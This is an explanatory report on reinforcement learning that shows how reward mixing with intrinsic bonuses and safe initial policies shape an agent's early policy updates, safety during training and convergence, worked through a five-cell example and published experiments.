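# Reward mixing and safe initial policies: how they constrain a learning agent's early updates

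## How an agent learns, and why its first updates matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers have used the method to train game players and robot controllers, and more recently in the later stages of training large language models. The agent's own behaviour produces the data it learns from, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed set of correct answers.

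This makes early training difficult, because the agent relies on its estimates to gather data when they are least accurate. Two methods shape this phase. Reward mixing adds a second signal to the task reward, such as a bonus for novelty or a penalty for danger. Safety initialisation starts learning from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already produces acceptable behaviour. Both methods work through the policy update.

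### A world of five cells

This example has five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Cell 4 is the goal. Entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Cell 0 is a hazard. Entering it also ends the episode, but gives no reward and incurs a cost of 1. All other moves have zero reward and zero cost.

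The cell the agent occupies is its state, and left and right are its actions. The states, actions, rules of movement, reward and a discount factor γ make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The discounted return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Here γ is 0.9, so an agent that walks straight to the goal collects its reward on the second move and earns a return of 0.9.

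The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and following the policy from then on. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

| Cell | Value if the agent flips a fair coin | Chance of ending in the hazard with the coin | Value if the agent always moves right |
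|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 (start) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

For the coin-flipping policy, moving right from cell 2 has an advantage of +0.225, and moving left has an advantage of −0.225. The best policy always moves right and never touches the hazard. Reward and cost therefore do not conflict in this world, and any harm happens before the agent has learned the best policy.

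### One update

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. A policy-gradient method changes them directly. The most common form, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give it, amounts to this rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α · average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) · Â(s, a) ]

The agent first runs its current policy and records what it did. For each recorded action, the algorithm computes Â, an estimate of the action's advantage, or how much better it did than expected. The algorithm then multiplies Â by the gradient ∇ log π(a | s), the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The resulting update makes the action more probable if Â is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm averages these updates and changes the policy's parameters by α times the average,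 where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the agent's probability of moving right in cell 2 to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5. With the true advantages and a learning rate of 1, one update raises θ to 0.11 and the probability to 0.53.

True advantages are unknown in practice. A simple estimate uses the reward just received, r, and a learned value function, V: Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Errors in V therefore affect the policy directly.

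### Limiting the size of a step

A gradient gives the direction of an update but not how large a step is reliable. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trace this difficulty to a simplified objective, which weights states by how often the old policy visited them, although the new policy will visit others. The mismatch does not matter for a small enough step, but it grows with the size of the step. They add that approximation and sampling error will typically leave some states in which the new policy's expected advantage is negative.

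Their remedy is to restrict how different the new policy may be from the old. The measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) writes out for two policies at one state as

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = Σ over actions of π_old(a | s) · log [ π_old(a | s) / π_new(a | s) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Changing a fair coin to a 60/40 split gives a KL divergence of 0.02, and changing it to 90/10 gives 0.51. If the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old one sometimes took, the divergence is infinite. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises the estimated improvement while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the states the old policy visited, below a limit δ. The policies within that limit form the trust region.

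Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the subject of the 2017 paper, achieves a similar effect with less computation. It takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it to an interval around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Once a favoured action is 1.2 times as probable as before, making it still more probable no longer improves the objective. Clipping removes only the incentive for larger changes, so a policy can still overshoot the interval. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region.

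Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. The second average was negative because on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, training left the agent far worse than the random policy it had started from. That average therefore does not mean that unrestricted updates fail on every task.

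Both methods measure distance from the *previous* policy, so the reference point changes with every update. If each update may multiply an action's probability by 1.2, four updates can raise it from 0.5 to nearly 1. A trust region therefore slows movement away from the initial policy but does not stop it. Stopping it requires a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which is a different method even when it also uses KL divergence.

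### Costs, limits and the two kinds of reward

So far the hazard has not affected learning, because entering cell 0 gives the same zero reward as wandering between cells 1 and 2. A constrained Markov decision process distinguishes the two by adding a cost function and a limit d. The agent must maximise its return using only policies whose expected total cost is at most d. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call the set of these policies the feasible policy set. It is one form of the safe region, as this report uses the term.

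Without discounting, the expected cost in the five cells is the chance of ending in cell 0. An agent that moves right with probability p in every cell ends there with probability (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 0.5 for the coin-flipper. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the agent is inside the safe region when p is at least 0.75.

Such a limit holds on average, so one episode in ten may still end badly. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish it from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step. A torque limit must be instantaneous, for example, if exceeding it once would break a robot's arm. The two kinds of constraint define violations differently, so violation figures from experiments that use different kinds are not directly comparable.

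A common way to enforce a limit on average cost is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. If the weight starts at zero, the cost doesn't affect the first policy update, and the weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) instead put the cost limit inside the trust-region step and prove a bound on how far one update can exceed it: √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose every action after it. The bound is useful because it shrinks with the step size δ, but its numerical value can be very loose. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, it permits an excess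 of 1.8 in a world where no episode can cost more than 1.

The reward for reaching cell 4 is the task reward, which measures how well the agent does the job its designers want done. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience or predictions, such as how rarely it has visited a state. The mixed reward is the task reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β is the mixing weight. The agent trains on the mixed reward, but the designers still judge it by the task reward. A cost, unlike these rewards, has a limit attached, and it affects learning only if the algorithm uses it.

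The initial policy is the one the agent follows before its first update. A newly initialised network often behaves much like the coin-flipper. A safe initial policy is one known beforehand to stay within the cost limit, such as p = 0.8 in the five cells, where the chance of ending in the hazard is about 0.06.

### How an early error feeds itself

An untrained value network produces arbitrary numbers. Suppose it gives cell 1 a value of 0.5 and every other cell zero. When the coin-flipping agent steps left from cell 2, the estimated advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The true advantage is −0.225, so the estimate has the wrong sign and is twice as large as it should be. An update on that one step raises the probability of moving left from 0.50 to 0.56 with a learning rate of 1, and to 0.90 with a learning rate of 10.

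The second problem is that the next batch of data comes from the changed policy, as in TRPO's basic sampling scheme, where the current policy generates the trajectories for its own update. If the agent turns left from cell 2 nine times in ten and still flips a coin elsewhere, the share of episodes that reach the goal falls from a half to about a tenth. The goal is the only source of reward, so the mistake itself makes evidence against it scarce. The agent visits cell 1 often, and episodes that end in the hazard will bring down the inflated estimate there. Even after that, little pushes the policy back to the right until some episode reaches cell 4 by luck.

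Reusing data makes this worse. Schulman and colleagues report that taking several optimisation steps on the same batch, under the plain objective, often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Limiting the size of each step caps the immediate damage, so at a 60/40 split the agent in the example still reaches the goal in 40% of episodes. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, bounding the change in the policy also bounds the change in which states it visits, so the next batch still resembles the last. A limit cannot correct the direction of the steps. Small steps based on the same bad estimate eventually end in the same place, but the delay gives the value function time to improve.

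Even accurate arithmetic would not make the first episodes safe, because nothing in the agent's data marks cell 0 as dangerous until the agent has entered it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) states that no method can guarantee training without failures if it lacks a model of how the system behaves. The missing knowledge has to come from outside, and a safe initial policy is one way to supply it. But a safe initial policy does not initialize the value function, and if that is still untrained, the first updates can undo the policy's safe behavior.

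### Three things that "stable" can mean

Claims that a method makes learning stable or safe run together three separate properties.

*Preservation of the best policy* means that the policy the agent should end up with is the same under the mixture as under the task reward. In the five cells, the task reward favours always moving right, so an added reward preserves the best policy if always moving right is still best under the mixture. This is a property of the reward, and one can check it without training anything.

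Training *converges* when the policy and the value estimates stop changing much. A run can converge to a poor policy, and it can fail to converge even when the reward has the right optimum.

*Safety during learning* concerns whether the agent stays within its cost limit during training. Two runs may both end with an agent that always moves right, even if the agent fell into cell 0 three times in one run and three hundred times in the other.

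*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes "safe exploration", where the constraints must hold throughout training, from "safe convergence", where only the final policy has to meet them. Safety during training does not always lower final performance, though the paper reports this as the usual view. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) tested a standard control algorithm, DDPG, on its own, with a reward shaped to discourage unwanted areas, and with a safety layer that corrects actions before the agent carries them out. Shaping the reward sped up convergence, and violations levelled off earlier and at a lower total than for plain DDPG, but they still accumulated. With the safety layer, there were no violations and convergence was also very fast. Crossing a boundary ended the episode in these tasks, so an agent that stayed inside had more chance to find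 the reward. Safety during training may well lower performance in tasks where the best route runs close to the hazard. The absence of violations in these experiments also does not guarantee that the safety layer will prevent them in other tasks.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, offers a similar division for added rewards that change during training. "Objective safety" means that the intended optimum is preserved. "Optimisation stability" means that learning remains numerically and statistically stable while its target moves, which is close to convergence as defined above. The third notion, "distributional robustness", is different because it concerns whether the source of the added reward stays calibrated on the states and actions that the changing policy produces. Poor calibration can cause unsafe behaviour, but an agent with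 a perfectly calibrated novelty estimate could still walk into cell 0 in every episode, because the test for calibration includes no cost or limit.

Bahrpeyma also states that the best-known mathematical guarantee for added rewards ensures only objective safety. The guarantee applies to rewards built from differences in a "potential" assigned to each state. It establishes which policies are optimal, but not what the learner does in any finite period of training, including its first hundred episodes.

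## What an added intrinsic reward does

The effect of an added reward on learning is easiest to see by following it through a single update.

### From the mixed reward to the update

At each step the agent trains on the mixed reward:

r = r_task + β · r_int

Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this sum a standard way to combine the two signals. They point out that it biases the problem, because the agent no longer solves exactly the task its designers set. An alternative listed in their review is to train a separate exploration policy on the intrinsic reward alone and let it gather data for the task policy.

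The learning algorithm works only with the sum. Returns are sums of rewards, so the value function for the mixed reward splits into two parts, V = V_task + β · V_int, and the estimated advantage splits in the same way. The policy-gradient rule then becomes

θ_new = θ_old + α · average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) · Â_task ] + αβ · average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) · Â_int ]

The intrinsic reward adds a second term to every update. This term may reinforce or oppose the one from the extrinsic reward, and their relative size depends on β and on the current sizes of the two advantages.

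In many tasks, the agent goes a long time without any task reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player must collect keys and cross many rooms, and an agent that acts at random finds the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). Until a task reward arrives, Â_task is zero apart from errors in the value estimates, so any systematic part of the update comes from the intrinsic reward.

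This is true for any β above zero. A small β shortens the steps without changing their direction. Some implementations of PPO cancel even that effect because they rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so β = 0.01 and β = 1 give practically the same update until the agent finds its first task reward.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rescaled advantages in this way and tested whether the added intrinsic reward helped. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a three-dimensional, nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a bonus for surprising outcomes typically learned to reach it every time. The maze had no hazards, but in an environment with hazards, the same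 early updates would reflect only what was new to the agent, not the task or the danger.

### Signals that pay for the unfamiliar

The simplest novelty signal is a visit count. If the agent has entered state s a total of N(s) times, the bonus for entering it is

r_int = 1/√N(s)

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Counting works when there are few states. It breaks down when the agent sees camera images, because almost every image is new and nearly every count would be 1.

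Prediction error extends the idea to such settings. The agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the model's error. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues used the squared distance ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖², where f is the model's prediction and φ(s′) is a compressed description of the state that actually followed. The error is large where the agent has little experience and usually shrinks as it gains more. They also trained agents on this bonus alone, without the game score, in 48 Atari games. The agents beat a random player in 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how the method compressed the images, and did worse than random in some. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place points where a curious player would go, which makes games a favourable test for novelty bonuses.

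Random network distillation (RND) gives the predictor a different problem. It uses two neural networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error:

r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The predictor's error on these meaningless numbers is a rough substitute for a visit count, because neural networks tend to predict better on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

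On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO with the RND bonus reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for an average human player. On Venture it scored 1,859, while PPO alone scored 0. The bonus made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither method found any positive reward in Pitfall!. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* concludes that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require the agent to save a key for a door many rooms away. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also finds the RND bonus inconsistent. Its method instead draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which allows a mathematical account of how the bonus shrinks.

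### Scale, and separate value functions

A prediction error has no natural unit. It can be thousands of times larger in one environment than in another, and it changes during training, so the same β can give the intrinsic reward a slight or an overwhelming influence. A reported β therefore means little without the rescaling used with it. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues divided the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, then weighted the task reward by 2 and the intrinsic reward by 1, which corresponds to β = 0.5. The curiosity study used an untuned β of 0.01 on five Atari games with sparse rewards, and the bonus raised the score in four of them. *CDE*, a 2025 method for language models, instead caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward.

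The task reward for a given event stays the same throughout training, while a novelty bonus falls as the agent repeats the event, so a single value function has to track a changing total. The RND agent therefore has one network with two outputs, one estimating V_task and the other V_int. The algorithm computes an advantage from each and adds them. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports that, contrary to expectation, this separation did not help by itself. When both kinds of return stopped at the end of an episode, one combined value estimate did slightly better than two.

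Separate value functions allow the intrinsic and task returns to treat the end of an episode differently, which matters for safety. Ordinarily, the return stops at "game over", so an agent that dies loses all the novelty it might still have found, which discourages risk. Burda and colleagues considered this discouragement excessive in a simulated game, where dying only means starting again. They let the intrinsic return continue into the next episode but still stopped the task return at "game over", so that the agent could not gain by repeatedly collecting an easy reward and dying. Agents trained on the bonus alone then explored more rooms, with one run reaching 21. Agents trained on both rewards also found more rooms, but their mean score hardly changed.

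In the curiosity study, returns also continued past the end of an episode, so death was "just another transition". The agents still learned to avoid dying in the games, because death sent them back to an opening scene they could already predict. This protection depends on the reset, so it would not help a robot that breaks in its first fall, and it would be weaker in an environment where each restart looks different.

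### Signals that pay for caution

An intrinsic reward can also favour states in which the agent keeps its options open. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use the standard definition:

E(s) = max over ω of I(S′; A | s)

Here I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, which measures how many bits of information about the next state an observer gains, on average, from knowing the action. The maximum is over ω, the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. A state scores high if different actions reliably lead to different next states, and zero if the agent's choice of action has no effect on the next state.

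In the five cells, left and right lead to different places from cells 1, 2 and 3, so each of those cells has an empowerment of 1 bit. Cells 0 and 4 have none because the episode ends there. Suppose the agent receives β for each bit in the cell it enters. It can walk to the goal for a discounted return of 0.9 + β or, with no time limit, keep moving between cells 2 and 3 for a return of 10β. The second return is higher when β exceeds 0.1, so above that weight the added reward keeps the agent from reaching the goal as well as the hazard.

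*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes penalising robots for moving into states where they have little control. The penalty would start high and decrease once the robot has learned basic safe skills. Rifel plans to test this on an inverted pendulum and then on a robot arm that must place objects without entering no-go zones. The research proposal gives only expected results, so there is no evidence in it yet that the penalty reduces collisions.

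A more direct form of caution is a charge for predicted danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, start from the observation that agents periodically return to catastrophic states after forgetting about them. A policy that avoids a danger stops collecting data about it, and later updates can then erase what the agent had learned. Their remedy is a second model that predicts F(s), the probability that a catastrophe is imminent, and a penalty in the learning objective based on that prediction. As an intrinsic reward, this is

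r_int = −F(s′)

"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" proves a bound on how much the fear penalty can lower average return. It also reports that agents with the penalty solved environments in which standard agents kept failing, and improved on several Atari games. The fear model addresses repeated catastrophes, but it cannot prevent the first one if it learns only from the agent's own experience.

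Side-effect penalties reduce the agent's reward when it changes the environment in ways the task does not require. One version compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and sets r_int to minus the distance between them. The designer does not have to list dangers but does have to choose a sensible measure of distance, and the penalty applies to harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

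### A novelty bonus in the five cells

Suppose the agent in the five cells now receives a bonus of 1/√N on entering a cell, where N is the number of times it has entered that cell, including this one. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it picks a direction in cell 2 and keeps to it for the whole trip. It must now choose between its 25th trip right and its first trip left.

Going right gives the agent a bonus of β/5 in cell 3 and, one step later, the task reward of 1 plus another β/5 in cell 4. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.2β + 0.9 × (1 + 0.2β), or 0.9 + 0.38β. Going left gives the full bonus twice and ends in the hazard, for a return of β + 0.9β = 1.9β. Going left therefore has the higher return when β exceeds 0.9/1.52, or about 0.59.

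| Reward on the agent's next trip | Value of going right | Value of going left into the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.90 | 0 |
| With the bonus, β = 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| With the bonus, β = 1 | 1.28 | 1.90 |
| With the bonus, β = 2 | 1.66 | 3.80 |
| With the bonus, β = 1, and a charge of 1 for entering cell 0 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

The bonus can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the policy goes right with probability 0.9. With the true values in the table and a learning rate of 1, the task reward alone would raise that probability to 0.907, while the mixed reward with β = 1 lowers it to 0.895. The agent has to go left before it can observe the bonus there, which at a probability of 0.1 happens on about one trip in ten.

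The bonus for going left also fades, so the attraction is temporary, but how long it lasts depends strongly on β. Once the agent has gone right so often that no bonus remains there, going right is worth 0.9 and the Nth trip left is worth 1.9β/√N. Entering the hazard again is therefore worth more than going right as long as N is below about 4.5β². That gives 4 entries at β = 1 and 17 at β = 2. Doubling β roughly quadruples the harm, even though the agent ends up with the correct policy in both cases. These counts are for an agent that knows the current values exactly. A real learner may make more visits because its value estimates lag behind the fading bonus.

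The result changes if a caution term adds an intrinsic penalty of 1 for entering cell 0. At β = 1, the first trip left is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 1.0, less than the 1.28 for the 25th trip right, so the agent keeps going right. If β multiplies both the bonus and the penalty, the weight at which the agent chooses the hazard rises from 0.59 to about 1.45.

The penalty reduces the hazard's attraction but does not remove it. Once the bonus on the right has fallen to zero, one trip left is still worth 1.0, compared with 0.9 for a trip right. The agent should therefore enter the hazard once instead of four times at β = 1, and once instead of 17 times at β = 2. The penalty affects the first trip only if something has already identified cell 0 as dangerous. An agent free to turn around could collect the bonus in cell 1 and retreat, but cell 0 would keep its full bonus until the agent entered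 it.

### Noise that never becomes familiar

The five-cell bonus fades, but a prediction-error bonus may not, because some outcomes are impossible to predict however much data the agent has. In the noisy-television problem, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors can earn reward indefinitely by watching random static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991, soon after he first used prediction errors as rewards. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment.

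In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

The randomness can come from the controls rather than from something like a television. The RND experiments compared RND with an agent whose bonus came from its error in predicting the next observation, in games that sometimes repeated the previous action at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never tell whether its next step would carry it across the boundary. It scored 400, against 8,152 for RND.

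RND was meant to solve this problem by having its predictor learn a fixed, deterministic function of the observation. But if the television keeps producing new images, the observations remain unfamiliar and the prediction error stays high. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time, and watching earned the highest intrinsic reward of the situations measured. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), adding a noisy room to a grid world lowered success rates modestly, by about 11% for PPO with RND and about 8% for a goal-seeking method without a novelty bonus. The RND agent spent two to four times as much time in the noisy room as the other agent, and continued to do so after it had found the goal.

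*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that some of these failures come from the reward itself, so a better learning algorithm would not avoid them. The paper sets learning aside and analyses policies that exactly maximise various intrinsic rewards. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play does not reveal this but keeps the display running, and the display responds to buttons with random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

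Inspection is more informative than watching the display, since an agent that knows the display's probabilities learns nothing from watching it. Yet with a count-based bonus and a horizon of at least 64 steps, every best policy skips inspection. Two prediction-based rewards also lead the agent to skip it at every discount factor below 1. Empowerment does too, because the running display gives the agent something to control. Rewarding information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, leads it to inspect at every discount factor below 1. Viteri and colleagues also prove more generally that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability, total undiscounted information gain is always higher under a strictly more informative policy.

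The alarm example involves no hazard, so it is not direct evidence about accidents, but it does weaken one reason for accepting them. Designers might tolerate some danger early in training so that the agent can gather information, but a novelty bonus can make the agent take that risk for observations that teach it nothing.

### When the unfamiliar is dangerous

The best-known observation of risk-seeking comes from the RND experiments of Burda and colleagues. Once their agent had obtained all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such situations are hard to reach and survive, so they stay rare in the agent's data and their bonus stays high. They described this behaviour but did not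 count deaths or compare the agent with one that had no bonus. Their observation also concerns a later stage of training.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) cite this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* as a risk-seeking tendency that remains in methods less vulnerable to noise. They say there has been little empirical study of such risks.

Mantiuk and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Their grid world contains lava, which kills the agent and ends the episode, and ice, which makes it slip at random. The agent starts in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. It receives no task reward in this experiment and learns a table of how its actions change the world. Each version of the agent had a different intrinsic reward and acted for 10,000 steps in each of five runs.

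The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states. It also often risked death, because it kept trying to predict its movements on the ice and slid into the lava. In theory, its reward should have ignored randomness that experience could not reduce, but in practice it did not do so reliably. The agent rewarded for empowerment avoided death entirely by staying in its starting state. Adding the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths than using either alone. The agent with the combined reward explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognised them.

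This experiment is the closest counterpart to the five-cell calculation with a hazard penalty, and it supports combining novelty with caution. The support is limited because the worlds were small and no task reward competed with the two intrinsic signals. Combining the signals also helped less when a neural network had to learn its own representation of the world from images. In that version, the empowerment agent explored its starting room but still did not get through the gap.

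A novelty bonus can also conflict with known good behaviour. *ExploreVLA* (2026), a study of automated driving, gives a bonus when a model is uncertain about the result of a planned manoeuvre. The bonus generally rose as the plan moved further from what an expert driver had done, but the type of change also mattered. In 1,000 scenes of straight driving, changing the car's speed moved the planned path 5.82 metres from the expert's on average and received a bonus of 0.04, while changing its direction moved the path only 2.15 metres and received 0.29. Leaving the expert's path is not necessarily unsafe, but this kind of bonus encourages the policy to do so before the alternative has been shown to be acceptable.

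The same measurement can serve the opposite purpose. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the driving agent also computes its prediction error, C, but receives no reward for it. The error sets a safety threshold instead:

threshold = τ_max − ρ(C) · (τ_max − τ_min)

where τ_max and τ_min are the highest and lowest thresholds allowed, and ρ rescales the error using its recent average. When the estimated danger passes the threshold, the system intervenes. A large prediction error lowers the threshold, so intervention becomes more likely in exactly the situations for which a novelty bonus would pay the agent most.

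## How the weight on the intrinsic reward affects convergence

In the five cells, the mixing weight β determined whether a novelty bonus led the agent into the hazard and how often it returned. That harm stopped once the bonus had faded. A badly chosen weight can also do lasting damage, because training may converge to a policy that is optimal for the mixed reward but performs poorly on the task.

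### When the mixed reward has the wrong optimum

Write J_task(π) for the expected task return of a policy π and J_int(π) for its expected intrinsic return. An agent trained on the mixed reward tries to maximise

J_mix(π) = J_task(π) + β · J_int(π)

If a policy earns ΔT less task return than the best policy for the task but ΔI more intrinsic return, it has the higher mixed return whenever the intrinsic reward's weight β is greater than ΔT/ΔI.

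For the empowerment reward in the five cells, this threshold was only 0.1. Above it, pacing between cells 2 and 3 yields more combined reward than walking to the goal, so more data and better value estimates make the agent more likely to end up pacing.

By the same comparison, a policy that maximises the mixed return gives up task return of at most β times the extra intrinsic return it collects, so a smaller β lowers the worst-case loss. In a world as simple as the five cells, a small enough β removes the loss entirely. But designers of a real task rarely know ΔT or ΔI before training, and errors in the value estimates may mask a very small bonus.

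*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid world to show an agent being distracted in this way. A spot at the top of the map gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Red dots appear in new random positions in a corridor at the bottom in each episode, so the RND bonus never fades. Over five runs, the agent with the bonus did worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone.

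Even under the mixed reward, the goal may be worth more than the corridor, since the goal gives reward at every step. Chen and colleagues describe the corridor as a possible local maximum, a policy that looks better than its neighbours and so keeps the agent there. If the bonus is much easier to find than the task reward, a fixed β can therefore do harm even when the mixed reward has the right optimum.

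### When training does not settle

In both of those cases training converges to the wrong result, but a changing intrinsic signal can also prevent convergence. Suppose two side rooms are equally new to the agent and each gives a bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit. The room the agent has visited less often gives the larger bonus, so the better choice switches after almost every trip, and the value function has to keep adjusting. If it estimates a room's bonus by averaging all the bonuses collected there, the estimate after 100 visits is 0.19, while the latest bonus was only 0.10.

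There is little direct evidence of this problem. Chen and colleagues remark that a value function was hard to fit when the weight on the task reward kept changing, and they replaced it with one that left out that weight. They didn't publish a controlled comparison.

Lowering β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, during training can remove the bias, but every change in β also changes the values the agent is trying to learn.

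### A constant weight

In most work with intrinsic rewards, researchers keep β constant and search for a good value before the main experiment, sometimes over a wide range. In each of six Atari games, Chen and colleagues tried five weights for the RND bonus, chosen so that the bonus ranged from far smaller to far larger than the task reward. The bonus and the task reward were roughly equal at β = 5 in Venture and at β = 388 in Enduro.

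Even after this adjustment for scale, no setting worked well in every game. A bonus about equal to the task reward substantially improved RND's score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. The difficulty of exploration was also a poor guide to how strong the bonus should be. Researchers usually consider James Bond easy to explore, yet a strong bonus did better there than a weak one.

### A weight that fades

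A schedule can start with a large β and reduce it as training goes on. In the linear version, the weight at iteration i is

β_i = β_max − (β_max − β_min) · i / I

until iteration I, after which it stays at β_min. If β_min is zero, the last part of training uses only the task reward, and the objective no longer has any bias. That doesn't guarantee a good final policy. By then the agent may have stopped trying the actions that would lead it out of the corridor.

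The schedule also fades the bonus over a set time, whether or not the agent has made progress. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus could disappear before the agent has found its first key. Chen and colleagues report that a linear fade outperformed ordinary RND across their Atari games. But their fading version also rescaled the task reward, so the fade may not account for the whole gain.

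### Tuning the weight by comparing two policies

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, adjusts the weight according to what the bonus is doing to the task return. It trains two policies together. The mixed policy, π_mix, learns from both rewards, and the task policy, π_task, learns to maximise the task reward alone. The aim is to maximise J_mix(π_mix) under one constraint:

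J_task(π_mix) = max over π of J_task(π)

The agent may collect as much novelty as it likes, provided that it earns as much task return as the best possible policy would. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so the algorithm uses the current task policy as a stand-in. It then turns the constraint into a term in the objective:

J_mix(π_mix) + μ · [ J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task) ]

The nonnegative multiplier μ sets how much a shortfall in task return counts. Task return appears twice in the objective, so the mixed policy in effect trains on (1 + μ) · r_task + r_int. Apart from overall scale, this is the ordinary mixed reward with β = 1/(1 + μ). In the experiments, μ started at 0.5, which corresponds to a β of 0.67.

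Training alternates between the policies. While the mixed policy acts, the algorithm uses the resulting data to improve the task policy, which can learn from places it would not have visited itself. Once the objective stops improving, the task policy acts instead, and the algorithm uses its data to improve the mixed policy. Chen and colleagues found that swapping at every iteration worked worse, perhaps because neither policy trained for long enough. PPO's clipping discourages the two policies from moving far apart, because data from one are of little use for improving the other if they behave very differently.

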